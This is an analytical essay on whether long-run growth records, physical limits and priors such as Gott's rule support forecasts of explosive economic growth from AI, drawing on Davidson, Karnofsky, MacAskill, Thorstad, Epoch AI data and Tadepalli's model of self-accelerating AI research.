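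Going by the data alone, Davidson gives some weight to both trends. He trusts the recent trend more for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives the older one more weight over longer periods. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed a draft of the report, wanted to give significant weight to the possibility that neither trend would hold. His *Comments on GWP Growth* uses the size of living things as a warning example. Organisms stayed microscopic for billions of years, then grew larger, eventually producing dinosaurs. Someone who extended that curve would have expected animals tall enough to grasp the Moon.

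A common objection to predictions of explosive growth is that 30% a year is far outside anything economists have observed. Even China, which could copy technology from richer countries, never sustained growth above 10%. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out future growth of 0.3% in 5000 BC and 3% in 1750.

This answers anyone who treats the highest past growth rate as a permanent ceiling. But a skeptic can use a more careful rule, that growth won't rise to ten times its previous range within about 80 years. On Davidson's own figures, that rule has never failed. He acknowledges that the rise from 0.3% to 3% took more than 150 years and that a rise to 30% by 2100 would be the fastest yet, but he replies that each tenfold rise has taken less time than the last, so we shouldn't assume the next must take centuries. That reply depends on growth having accelerated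 smoothly, which Garfinkel disputes. If Garfinkel is right, the record contains one well-documented rise to modern growth rates, and nobody can tell from one rise whether the next will be quicker.

The choice of starting date and model makes an enormous difference to the forecast:

| Record | How someone extends it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 1965 | Growth keeps slowing with each doubling | Well below today's growth rate |
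| Frontier output per person since 1900 | Steady growth | About 2% a year |
| World output since 10,000 BC | Roodman's hyperbola | 30% growth around 2043 |
| World output since 10,000 BC | Davidson's variant, tied to recent growth | 30% growth around 2082 |
| World output since prehistory | Hanson's growth modes | A jump within a century to doubling every two weeks |
| World output over the last million years | Roodman's model | A 98% chance of eventual collapse |

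The last row comes from fitting the model to data that include hundreds of thousands of years of hunting and gathering. Davidson gives it little weight, because ideas couldn't spread quickly before people had language, and people couldn't accumulate much capital before they settled down. Those are good reasons to start later, but they are also claims about what causes growth, and similar claims could justify starting in 1900. We can't tell which part of the record is relevant without some account of why growth sped up and why it stopped speeding up.

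### What broke the acceleration

Davidson's account begins with the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can copy every factory and produce twice as much without inventing anything twice. If its technology also becomes twice as productive, output rises fourfold.

Roodman shows how this leads to accelerating growth. Take an economy with one unit each of labor, physical capital, education and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units of each input in the next generation instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

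For this to happen, an economy must be able to turn more output into more of every important input, including people. This was possible for most of history. Better farming produced more food, which let more children survive, and some of them had further ideas. In a plain-language post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop.

In the richer countries, the loop broke around 1880 with the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children even as they became wealthier. New ideas still made people richer but no longer made them more numerous. If the loop had caused the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterward, and in the leading economies it did. This would also explain why Roodman's model has overpredicted growth since then, because it assumes in effect that more output still leads to more people.

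A commenter in the forum discussion *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* pointed out that the world has several times as many people as it had in 1880, but growth hasn't sped up to match, as we would expect if more people mean more ideas. Davidson answers that ideas get harder to find, so a steadily growing population may be needed just to keep growth constant. Acceleration requires the number of people looking for ideas to grow faster and faster, which happened only while extra output went into supporting more people.

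A rival explanation is that growth stopped accelerating mainly because ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century, and less because birth rates fell. Davidson tested both explanations in several growth models. Growth kept accelerating as long as population responded to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as they actually have, but the acceleration ended when population stopped responding, even if ideas were easier to find. This makes the demographic explanation more plausible, but only to the extent that the models are right, and Davidson thinks it is reasonable to remain uncertain.

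Most economists who write about very long-run growth instead emphasize a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution. In one such model, production depends heavily on land until technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that need less of it. Growth rises once, when they switch. Roodman's model failed to predict the fast growth of the 19th century, which fits a one-off change better than a smooth feedback loop. Korinek also prefers a structural break as the explanation. Davidson acknowledges that such theories give less reason to think AI would make growth accelerate again.

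The feedback loop gives such a reason. Suppose AI systems could do any job a person can do, at lower cost. The labor supply would then be human workers plus AI workers, and companies could use their profits to build more AI workers. More ideas would lead to more output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Output could create workers again, as it did before 1880, but without the twenty years it takes to raise a child.

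If Davidson is right about this, we can't use the long record to predict a date. Roodman's 2047 comes from a model whose central assumption stopped being true in the richest countries well over a century ago, and Davidson says we shouldn't trust such models by default unless AI can replace human workers. Korinek agrees that the growth record can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive. He would instead look for evidence that technology has slowly become better at replacing labor over the past two centuries, but in his review of the draft he saw no clear sign of this in the data.

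The 150-year record is the better guide as long as growth depends on human workers, though it probably overstates future growth because the number of workers is rising more slowly. The 10,000-year record becomes relevant if output can once again be turned into labor. Skeptics who rely on the recent trend assume this won't happen before 2100, while defenders who extend the older one assume it will.

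## What does a limit thousands of years away say about this century?

The readers who told Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years had a point about timing. By his figures, steady growth could last 8,200 years, and the 74 years left until 2100 are less than 1% of that.

Karnofsky's defense of the long view doesn't help with a question about the next 74 years, because it treats even several thousand years as brief. He imagines an observer billions of years old, to whom the present pace of growth has only just begun and a few thousand more years of it would pass almost instantly.

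It also isn't obvious what to infer from how recently the growth regime began. Most of its life may still be ahead, or its record may be too short to give much evidence that it will last. These two interpretations lead to very different probabilities for this century.

### A latest date is not a hazard rate

The physical limit sets the latest date by which steady growth must end. A forecast for this century needs the hazard rate, the chance that steady growth ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Nobody lives to 150, so a 20-year-old will certainly die within 130 years, but their chance of dying in the next year is much lower than 1 in 130. Life insurers estimate that chance from records of deaths at each age, and the maximum human lifespan hardly affects the estimate.

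Someone who accepts that steady growth can't go on for another ten thousand years could think its chance of ending each year is 1% or 0.1%. At 1%, the chance that it ends by 2100 is about 52%. At 0.1%, that chance is 7%, yet steady growth still has only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of lasting 8,200 years.

So we need a further assumption to get the hazard rate. The calculations below show what different assumptions imply, but they don't estimate the real chance.

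The simplest assumption is that steady growth is equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years. The chance that it ends by 2100 is then 74/8,200, or about 0.9%. If explosion, stagnation and collapse are equally likely endings, the chance of an explosion by 2100 is about 0.3%, and raising that to even odds would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 330.

Under this prior, the hazard rate rises with time, from 1 in 8,200 in the first year to 1 in 4,100 at the halfway point and certainty in the last year, so the prior is less neutral than it looks. The only information it uses about the regime is its latest possible end date.

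### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. He thought of it in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott assumed that his visit hadn't come at a special moment in the Wall's history. If so, there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case the Wall would last for between one third and three times its current age. That gave a range of 2⅔ to 24 more years, and the Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

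In general, the rule gives something of age $a$ the following chance of surviving at least $t$ more years:

$$P = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

Frontier growth has been steady for about 150 years. Its chance of lasting another 74 is 150/224, or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that it ends by 2100. If an explosion accounts for a third of that 33%, its probability is 11%, and evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8 would raise it to even odds. That 11% is nearly forty times the probability from the first prior, although both calculations give an explosion the same one-third share.

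An older rule, from Pierre-Simon Laplace, leads to the same formula. If an event has failed to happen in $n$ trials, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next trial at $1/(n+2)$. This is hard to apply to a stretch of time, because nobody knows what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. The chance of another quiet decade is 67% if a decade is one trial, but 52% if each year is a trial. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches the one Gott's formula gives.

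*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains why a rule like this can make sense even for something that never gets sturdier. If a regime has a constant but unknown hazard rate, each year it survives is evidence that the rate is low, because a regime with a high rate would probably have ended early. The estimated rate therefore falls as the regime ages, roughly as one divided by its age.

This reasoning lets us calculate how strongly the track record supports the skeptic. After 150 years of steady growth, the chance of ten more is 94%, but the chance of another 74 is only two in three.

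### Why 33% is probably too high

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott misuses his own rule. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that the rule holds for a sample of things picked without regard to their age. For example, about half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives. But a 60-year-old in the crowd doesn't have an even chance of living to 120. Once someone knows a thing's age, they should start from what they already believed about how long such things last and rule out only lifespans shorter than that age.

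In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in and around his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of doing so, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall. Gott replied that he didn't do bets. All six dogs had died by 2008, and none had reached twice its age.

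Some of Gott's predictions have also succeeded. He predicted how much longer the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993 would stay open. By 2016, Ord reports, 42 of them had closed, all within Gott's 95% range. But that range is very wide, from 1/39 of a thing's present age to 39 times its age. For steady growth, it would be between about 4 and 5,850 more years, which hardly anyone on either side would dispute.

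Caves concludes that the rule is a reasonable guess only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Dogs have a typical lifespan, and growth has time scales too, such as the decades over which the United Nations expects world population to level off. Caves adds that watching how something develops is usually more informative than refining a prior about it.

Rules like Laplace's may also give too high a probability to events without precedent. The post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first period. Sevilla and Erdil similarly expect their own version to do badly when the record is short and there is good reason to think an event will take a long time. This problem applies more to growth of 30% a year, which has no precedent, than to the end of a growth regime, which has happened before.

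### How much the limit adds

Gott's rule doesn't depend on the physical limit. Taken literally, it gives steady growth a 1.8% chance of lasting more than 8,200 years. If physics rules that out, spreading the 1.8% over the remaining possibilities raises the chance that steady growth ends by 2100 from 33.0% to 33.6%. Even a limit only 1,000 years away would raise it to no more than 38%.

The same reasoning works for any prior. Suppose that someone gives probability $p$ to steady growth outlasting the limit, then learns that this is impossible. The probability of every other future goes up by a factor of

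$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The reply can therefore make a large difference to someone who was nearly certain that steady growth would last forever. If they gave that a 90% chance and an explosion this century a 1% chance, ruling out permanent steady growth raises the chance of an explosion to 10%. But a skeptic such as Vinding, who already expects growth to fade, gives permanent steady growth almost no chance, so ruling it out barely changes the chance of an explosion.

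Even the first person might not end up at 10%, since most of the 90% could move to steady growth that lasts a few more centuries and then ends.

### The limit is a reason to slow down

A ceiling on output is a reason to expect growth to slow as the economy approaches it, but not to expect growth to speed up first. The ceiling implies only that any explosion in growth would have to be short. An economy growing at 30% a year would take about 620 years to reach the size it would reach in 8,200 years at 2%, and one that doubles every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years, according to Karnofsky.

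The ceiling itself cannot end steady growth before 2100 either, because the economy would still have room to grow by a factor of almost $10^{70}$ at that point. If growth leaves its present path this century, the cause will be something else, such as falling birth rates, a war or a new technology, and the probability of an explosion depends on how likely each of these is. A gradual slowdown may already have begun, in which case one of the outcomes included in Gott's 33% has occurred without bringing an explosion any closer.

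The one-third share is therefore the weakest number in both calculations. It comes only from treating three listed futures as equally likely. The table varies this share and the date at which steady growth began. Each cell shows the chance of an explosion by 2100, followed by the Bayes factor needed for even odds.

| When steady growth ends | Explosion gets 1/3 | Explosion gets 1/10 | Explosion gets 1/100 |
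|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, regime began in 1950 | 16% (5) | 4.9% (19) | 0.5% (about 200) |
| Gott's rule, regime began in 1876 | 11% (8) | 3.3% (29) | 0.3% (about 300) |
| Gott's rule, regime began in 1826 | 9% (10) | 2.7% (36) | 0.3% (about 370) |
| Equally likely in each of 8,200 years | 0.3% (about 330) | 0.09% (about 1,100) | 0.009% (about 11,000) |

A 1950 start date matches Karnofsky's "Business As Usual" chart, and 1826 matches his remark that growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of hundred years old. Moving between those dates changes the answer by a factor of less than two, while cutting the share from a third to a hundredth changes it by a factor of 33. So a skeptic who thinks that growth regimes nearly always end in a slowdown can accept Gott's rule, use the 1950 start date and still ask for strong evidence.

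Karnofsky put the chance of an explosion this century at 5% to 10%, based on economic trends alone. That is within the range Gott's rule gives for shares between a tenth and a third, though he did not use a calculation like this one.

### Is this the most important century?

Karnofsky faces a harder version of the timing problem when he argues that this may be the most important century of all, because only one century can be the most important and there may be a great many of them. In his essay on the burden of proof, he estimates the odds. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on how "human" is defined. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 human centuries in all, so a randomly chosen one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below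 1 in 10 million.

He answers that we live early. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, then people alive today are among the first, and a civilization more plausibly sets its course early in its history. He suggests that people might well launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 100,000 years, or that they have a 10% chance of doing so within 10,000. Either estimate implies about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it happens in any given century.

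That is still far below Karnofsky's estimate. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two thirds. If it arrives, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable galaxy-wide civilization. He gives this century a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important, depending on whether the claim includes the last step. He describes the gap as roughly a hundredfold and accepts that it leaves a burden of proof. Going from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30% requires a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430.

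The philosopher William MacAskill is much more doubtful. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) examines the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill calls a time influential if a given amount of money or effort spent then can be expected to do an unusual amount of good. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. By comparison, he says, a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3.

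MacAskill also worries about how people come to believe that they live at the most influential time ever. Events of our own time seem important because we can see them, and people who want more action against catastrophes have a motive to think the danger is at its peak. If an argument seems to show that our time is the most influential, he thinks it more likely that the argument contains a mistake.

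MacAskill agrees with Karnofsky that growth can't stay this fast for another 10,000 years, and he thinks today's rapid economic and technological progress is the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. If technology decides the future, for instance, the decisive inventions are more likely to come when people are inventing quickly. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time is a period of fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us.

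The distant limit matters a lot because it makes fast-growing centuries scarce. If 2% growth can last only another 82 centuries, a decisive century that needs fast growth must be one of about a hundred rather than one of tens of millions. That removes most of the astronomical prior against this century being decisive. But as MacAskill points out, it gives no reason to pick this century over others in the next few millennia. Spreading his 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same figure Karnofsky started with.

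A prior could also favor early centuries directly. Toby Ord suggested one in comments on an earlier version of MacAskill's chapter, and MacAskill rejects it in a footnote. He objects that it would have predicted that the most influential people very likely lived in the past, and that its results depend heavily on which group of people one counts. He thinks if early people have more influence, this should follow from specific facts about their situation, such as living on a single planet.

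None of these numbers applies directly to explosive growth. Growth could exceed 30% a year for a decade without settling the fate of the galaxy, so predicting an explosion requires less than claiming that this is the most important century. Karnofsky can therefore, without contradiction, give an explosion a 5% to 10% chance based on economic trends while starting from 1 in 1,000 for the larger claim.

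### Starting the clock with AI research

If AI would cause an explosion, it makes more sense to ask how long people have been trying to build AI than how long growth has been steady. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) considers what someone should have expected in 2021 if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began. Once a year, this person learns how much effort has gone into the field and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost.

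By the end of 2020, researchers had tried to build AGI for 64 years without success, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and 20% by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the rule would have given researchers an even chance of building AGI in their first year. He looks instead at how often people achieve other ambitious technological goals, and at how often technologies transform work and society. From these he settles on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, though he finds anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. With 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 falls to 4%.

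Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, however. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have both grown so quickly that a few recent years contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raises the 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raises it to 15%. After averaging over such choices, and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrives at these figures:

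| AGI by | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson's correction can change the result of Gott's rule just as much. Suppose someone in 1876 had given steady growth a 1 in 300 chance of ending in its first year. After 150 years of steady growth, the same method gives a 14% chance that it ends by 2100, less than half of Gott's 33%. If a third of that 14% is assigned to an explosion, the chance of an explosion is just under 5%, and raising it to even odds would take evidence with a Bayes factor of 20.

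Karnofsky uses Davidson's figures to argue that forecasts of transformative AI don't face an enormous burden of proof. Going from Davidson's 20% by 2100 to Karnofsky's own two thirds takes a Bayes factor of 8, far less than 330. But the 20% is based on the short history of AI research and the speed at which investment was rising, not on the physical limits to growth. It is also a prior for AGI, so getting a prior for explosive growth means multiplying it by the chance that AGI would cause such growth.

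Davidson wrote in 2021 and deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, so his figures are a starting point for that year, not a forecast for this one. More recent growth forecasts vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. At the low end is a scenario based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI adds about 0.12 percentage points a year for a decade. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by 2030. A ceiling 8,200 years away is compatible with both forecasts.

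## Does the argument carry over to AI, and what does evidence from AI add?

Evidence about AI might help us choose between such different growth forecasts. But the reply is about world output and Thorstad's doubts are about machine intelligence, so the reply needs an extra step to bear on those doubts.

### Machine intelligence and world output

*Summary* (Harris, 2024) condensed Thorstad's paper for an online forum, and several researchers who commented there thought he had overlooked economics. Jaime Sevilla argued that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and output can pay for more AI, even when ideas keep getting harder to find. Thorstad answered that the paper was about "the technological singularity, not the economic singularity", and he was happy to leave the economic one to economists. Matthew Barnett saw no real distinction between the two,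 because economists generally consider innovation the main source of long-run growth.

A commenter on another summary of the paper cited Roodman's work against Thorstad, arguing that if growth has followed a hyperbola for thousands of years, it isn't extraordinary to expect it to roughly continue doing so. The commenter granted that this doesn't imply a singularity in intelligence, but thought a very large rise in machine intelligence would be unsurprising in a world whose economy was exploding.

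That may be right, but the question then becomes whether economic growth will explode. Suppose explosive growth has a 10% chance, the top of Karnofsky's range from economic trends alone, and an intelligence explosion is 80% likely if growth does explode. The chance of both is then 8%. Whatever chance of explosive growth the long record supports, the chance of both can't be higher. Roodman's hyperbola, moreover, has overpredicted growth since the link between output and population broke.

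An intelligence explosion and a growth explosion could also each happen without the other. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation expects an intelligence explosion, but struggles to imagine the economy ever sustaining growth of 30% a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes, thinks the most likely course is ordinary growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone within seconds. In that case, a growth explosion would never show up in economic statistics. Conversely, machines no cleverer than people could transform the economy if they were cheap to copy. Harris points out that automating most human work doesn't by itself imply AI smart enough to overpower us.

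In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed defining the singularity hypothesis by growth, for instance as the economy growing more than tenfold within a decade. Tenfold growth in a decade is about 26% a year, close to Davidson's threshold. The reply applies directly to this kind of hypothesis, but Thorstad set out to criticize a different one.

Machine intelligence would lead to explosive growth only if machines did nearly all the work that now holds growth back, firms adopted them, and factories, mines and power stations expanded quickly.

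A good measure of machine intelligence would help, but the available ones give different impressions. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess, Go and protein folding. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, shows a similar pattern. Its index of model capabilities has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Meanwhile, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year.

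Other measures rise exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, looks at how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this length has doubled every four to seven months. So whether progress in AI looks linear or exponential depends partly on the measure. Neither kind of measure shows how much a more capable model would add to world output.

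### AI spending is outgrowing the economy

The argument that "this can't go on" applies to AI on a much shorter timescale than to the world economy. Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, has doubled about every five months since 2020, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The largest sites now approach a gigawatt, and the world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average. If the doubling continued, in about ten years one data center would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now.

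By contrast, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling, by about 13-fold a year according to a September 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. The rate varies greatly with the score, and an older range from Epoch AI runs from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, something that costs a dollar today would cost less than a hundred-billionth of a dollar in ten years. Better software accounts for some of the fall, so the physical limits to computation don't constrain it directly, but hardly anyone would expect it to continue at that rate for ten years.

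Spending gives the clearest deadline, because companies can't spend more on AI than the world produces. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% real growth and 4.7% inflation this year, which together imply growth of about 8% in world output in current prices.

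If AI spending grows by a fraction $g$ each year and world output keeps growing by 8%, then

$$\text{share of output after } t \text{ years} = 1\% \times \left(\frac{1+g}{1.08}\right)^t$$

The table shows how long AI spending would take to grow from 1% of world output in 2026 to each of three larger shares. All investment, including houses, roads and machinery, now makes up about a quarter of world output.

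| Yearly growth in AI spending | 10% of output | 25% of output | All output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 years | 31 years | 44 years |
| 40% | 9 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| 70% | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 100% | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years |

The arithmetic can be even more extreme for a single company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is quadrupling every year. At that rate, it would exceed world output in about six years.

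Karnofsky's image of a plane running out of runway therefore fits AI spending much better than it fits the economy, which has more than 8,000 years of runway on his figures. But the same problem of direction arises, because AI spending can stop outgrowing the economy if spending slows down or if the economy speeds up to match it. Spending could keep rising by 70% a year at a constant share of output only if output also rose by 70% a year. The alternative is for spending growth to fall from 70% to around 8%, as we would ordinarily expect of a small industry that had grown large.

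Growth in the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute has also grown because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs could last a full year by around 2029 (range 2026 to 2036), after which developers would lose this source of growth. Epoch AI's newsletter on frontier labs concludes that compute can't keep growing as it has unless AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It predicts no sudden halt in AI progress, because developers would keep adding chips even if spending stayed flat, and the chips would keep improving.

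So the limit on AI spending affects when an explosion is likely to happen, but it isn't a reason to expect one. In Davidson's prior for AGI, a year has more chances of success if researchers use much more computing power than before. If computing power must grow more slowly after the early 2030s, an unusually large share of the probability falls before then. Someone who sees no explosion by then should lower their estimate for the following decades more than if today's growth in computing power could continue for a century.

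### World growth in 2026

None of this has yet produced unusual growth. In October 2026, the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% that year, after 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027. It forecast American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. Kurtenbach reports that the AI boom is helping to offset the damage from expensive oil and gas.

Much of that help may come from building AI rather than from using it. If spending on chips and data centers rose by 70% to reach 1% of world output, the increase would equal about 0.4% of world output. Some of that money would otherwise have been invested elsewhere, so the contribution to growth is probably smaller. That contribution would appear in the growth figures even if the data centers never made anyone more productive.

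Ordinary growth in 2026 is evidence against an explosion, but only weak evidence if the explosion could come at any time before 2100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth below 5% this year was 95% likely if an explosion is coming this century and 99.9% likely if it isn't. The Bayes factor is then about 0.95, which lowers a 10% probability of an explosion only to 9.6%. The growth figures are much stronger evidence against Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% by 2030. If the IMF's forecast for 2027 is right, growth would have to rise almost ninefold between 2027 and 2030.

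Growth figures also reflect wars, oil prices and other things, so economists have tried to estimate AI's effect on productivity directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews their estimates. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity. Other estimates run from 0.25 to 1.3 points. Even the highest would only raise productivity growth from, say, 1% a year to 2.3%.

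These projections depend on which tasks AI can do and how many firms adopt it, and the range of 0.5 to 1.3 points starts from the tasks that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do. They are therefore poor evidence about machines that could do almost any job. Direct evidence from the labor market is mixed. One American study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but no strong link between it and firms' adoption of AI. Karger and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

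### Forecasts for a world with very capable AI

In a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues also asked people what they expected. According to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which reposts the survey's announcement, they questioned 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat more than official forecasts but well within the normal range.

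In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents then considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In this scenario, machines can do years of research in months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory. Economists gave it an average probability of 14%.

Even if it came true, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the corresponding medians for AI experts at 3.7% and 5.3%. For comparison, the American economy grew by about 4% a year in the postwar boom.

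As with the older survey that Davidson described, we can't tell from these medians what chance respondents would give to 30% growth. Someone who gave it a one in ten chance could still have a median forecast of 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts were much more uncertain for the rapid scenario than for the future in general. The scenario also describes what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, and respondents could reasonably expect laws and habits to delay adoption for years.

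Expert forecasts of AI itself have a mixed record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date by which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Answers also change substantially with the wording of the question. In another survey, the median expert expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040. Such a technology need not cause explosive growth. Electricity would surely qualify, and Hammond links it to an upturn in American productivity in the 1930s that raised growth by only about half a percentage point.

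Davidson's 2021 report is useful for sorting this evidence, although its numbers are now history. It breaks the question into two parts:

P(explosive growth by 2100) = P(sufficiently advanced AI by 2100) × P(explosive growth, given such AI)

Davidson put the probability of the first part at more than 30% and of the second at more than a third, for a combined probability of more than 10%. Nearly all the striking AI news since then bears on the first part. But if the second part has a probability of one third, even certainty that such AI is coming would raise the combined probability only from 10% to 33%, a Bayes factor of 4.5.

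Economists and believers in explosive growth disagree most about the second part. In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labor. The median economist in the survey considered something close to such AI and forecast growth of 3.5%. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views about the effects of very capable AI, rather than about how soon it would arrive. A skeptic could therefore see AI pass many tests and have little reason to revise the part of the prior they care about most.

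### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI might accelerate its own development well before it transforms the rest of the economy. AI companies report that their models already speed up their research, but each measures the speedup differently. Tadepalli models what would happen if AI improved AI research while computing power and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. If progress kept accelerating even under those conditions, that would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

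In the model, progress increases both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work that each unit of computing power can do on those tasks. Neither can replace the other, because research tasks depend on each other. With unlimited computing power, AI that could do half the tasks would raise research capacity to only about six times what the human researchers could manage alone, and AI that could do 90% of them would raise it to about 370 times. Greater capability can't make up for a lack of efficiency gains either, because the fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

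Tadepalli expresses the conditions as two rates of return:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ measures how much efficiency improves as AI technology advances, and $\mu$ measures how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The exponent $\beta$ again measures how much harder each advance makes the next. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which lowers $\lambda$. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what it produces on each side.

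From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from their ranges of uncertainty, an explosion happens in 49% of the simulations. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

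This is a serious answer to part of Thorstad's case. The model assumes that good ideas get harder to find and that some tasks hold up the rest, yet growth still explodes in about half the simulations. Someone who had given such an explosion a 1% chance because of diminishing returns should now give it a higher chance, but it needn't be as high as 49%, because that figure depends on the model being right. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, which could hold up progress too.

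An explosion in the model could also be much milder than the one Thorstad has in mind. In the long run, the growth rate of AI technology is proportional to total research effort raised to the power $r^* - 1$, where $r^*$ is the smaller of the two returns. With a return of 1.07, a thousandfold increase in total research would raise the growth rate by only about 60%. The model also holds $\eta$, $\mu$ and $\beta$ constant however advanced AI becomes. As Harris explains, Thorstad's main complaint about an earlier argument for the singularity was that it used evidence from particular moments to support a claim about the whole course of growth. Estimates from a few recent years have the same weakness.

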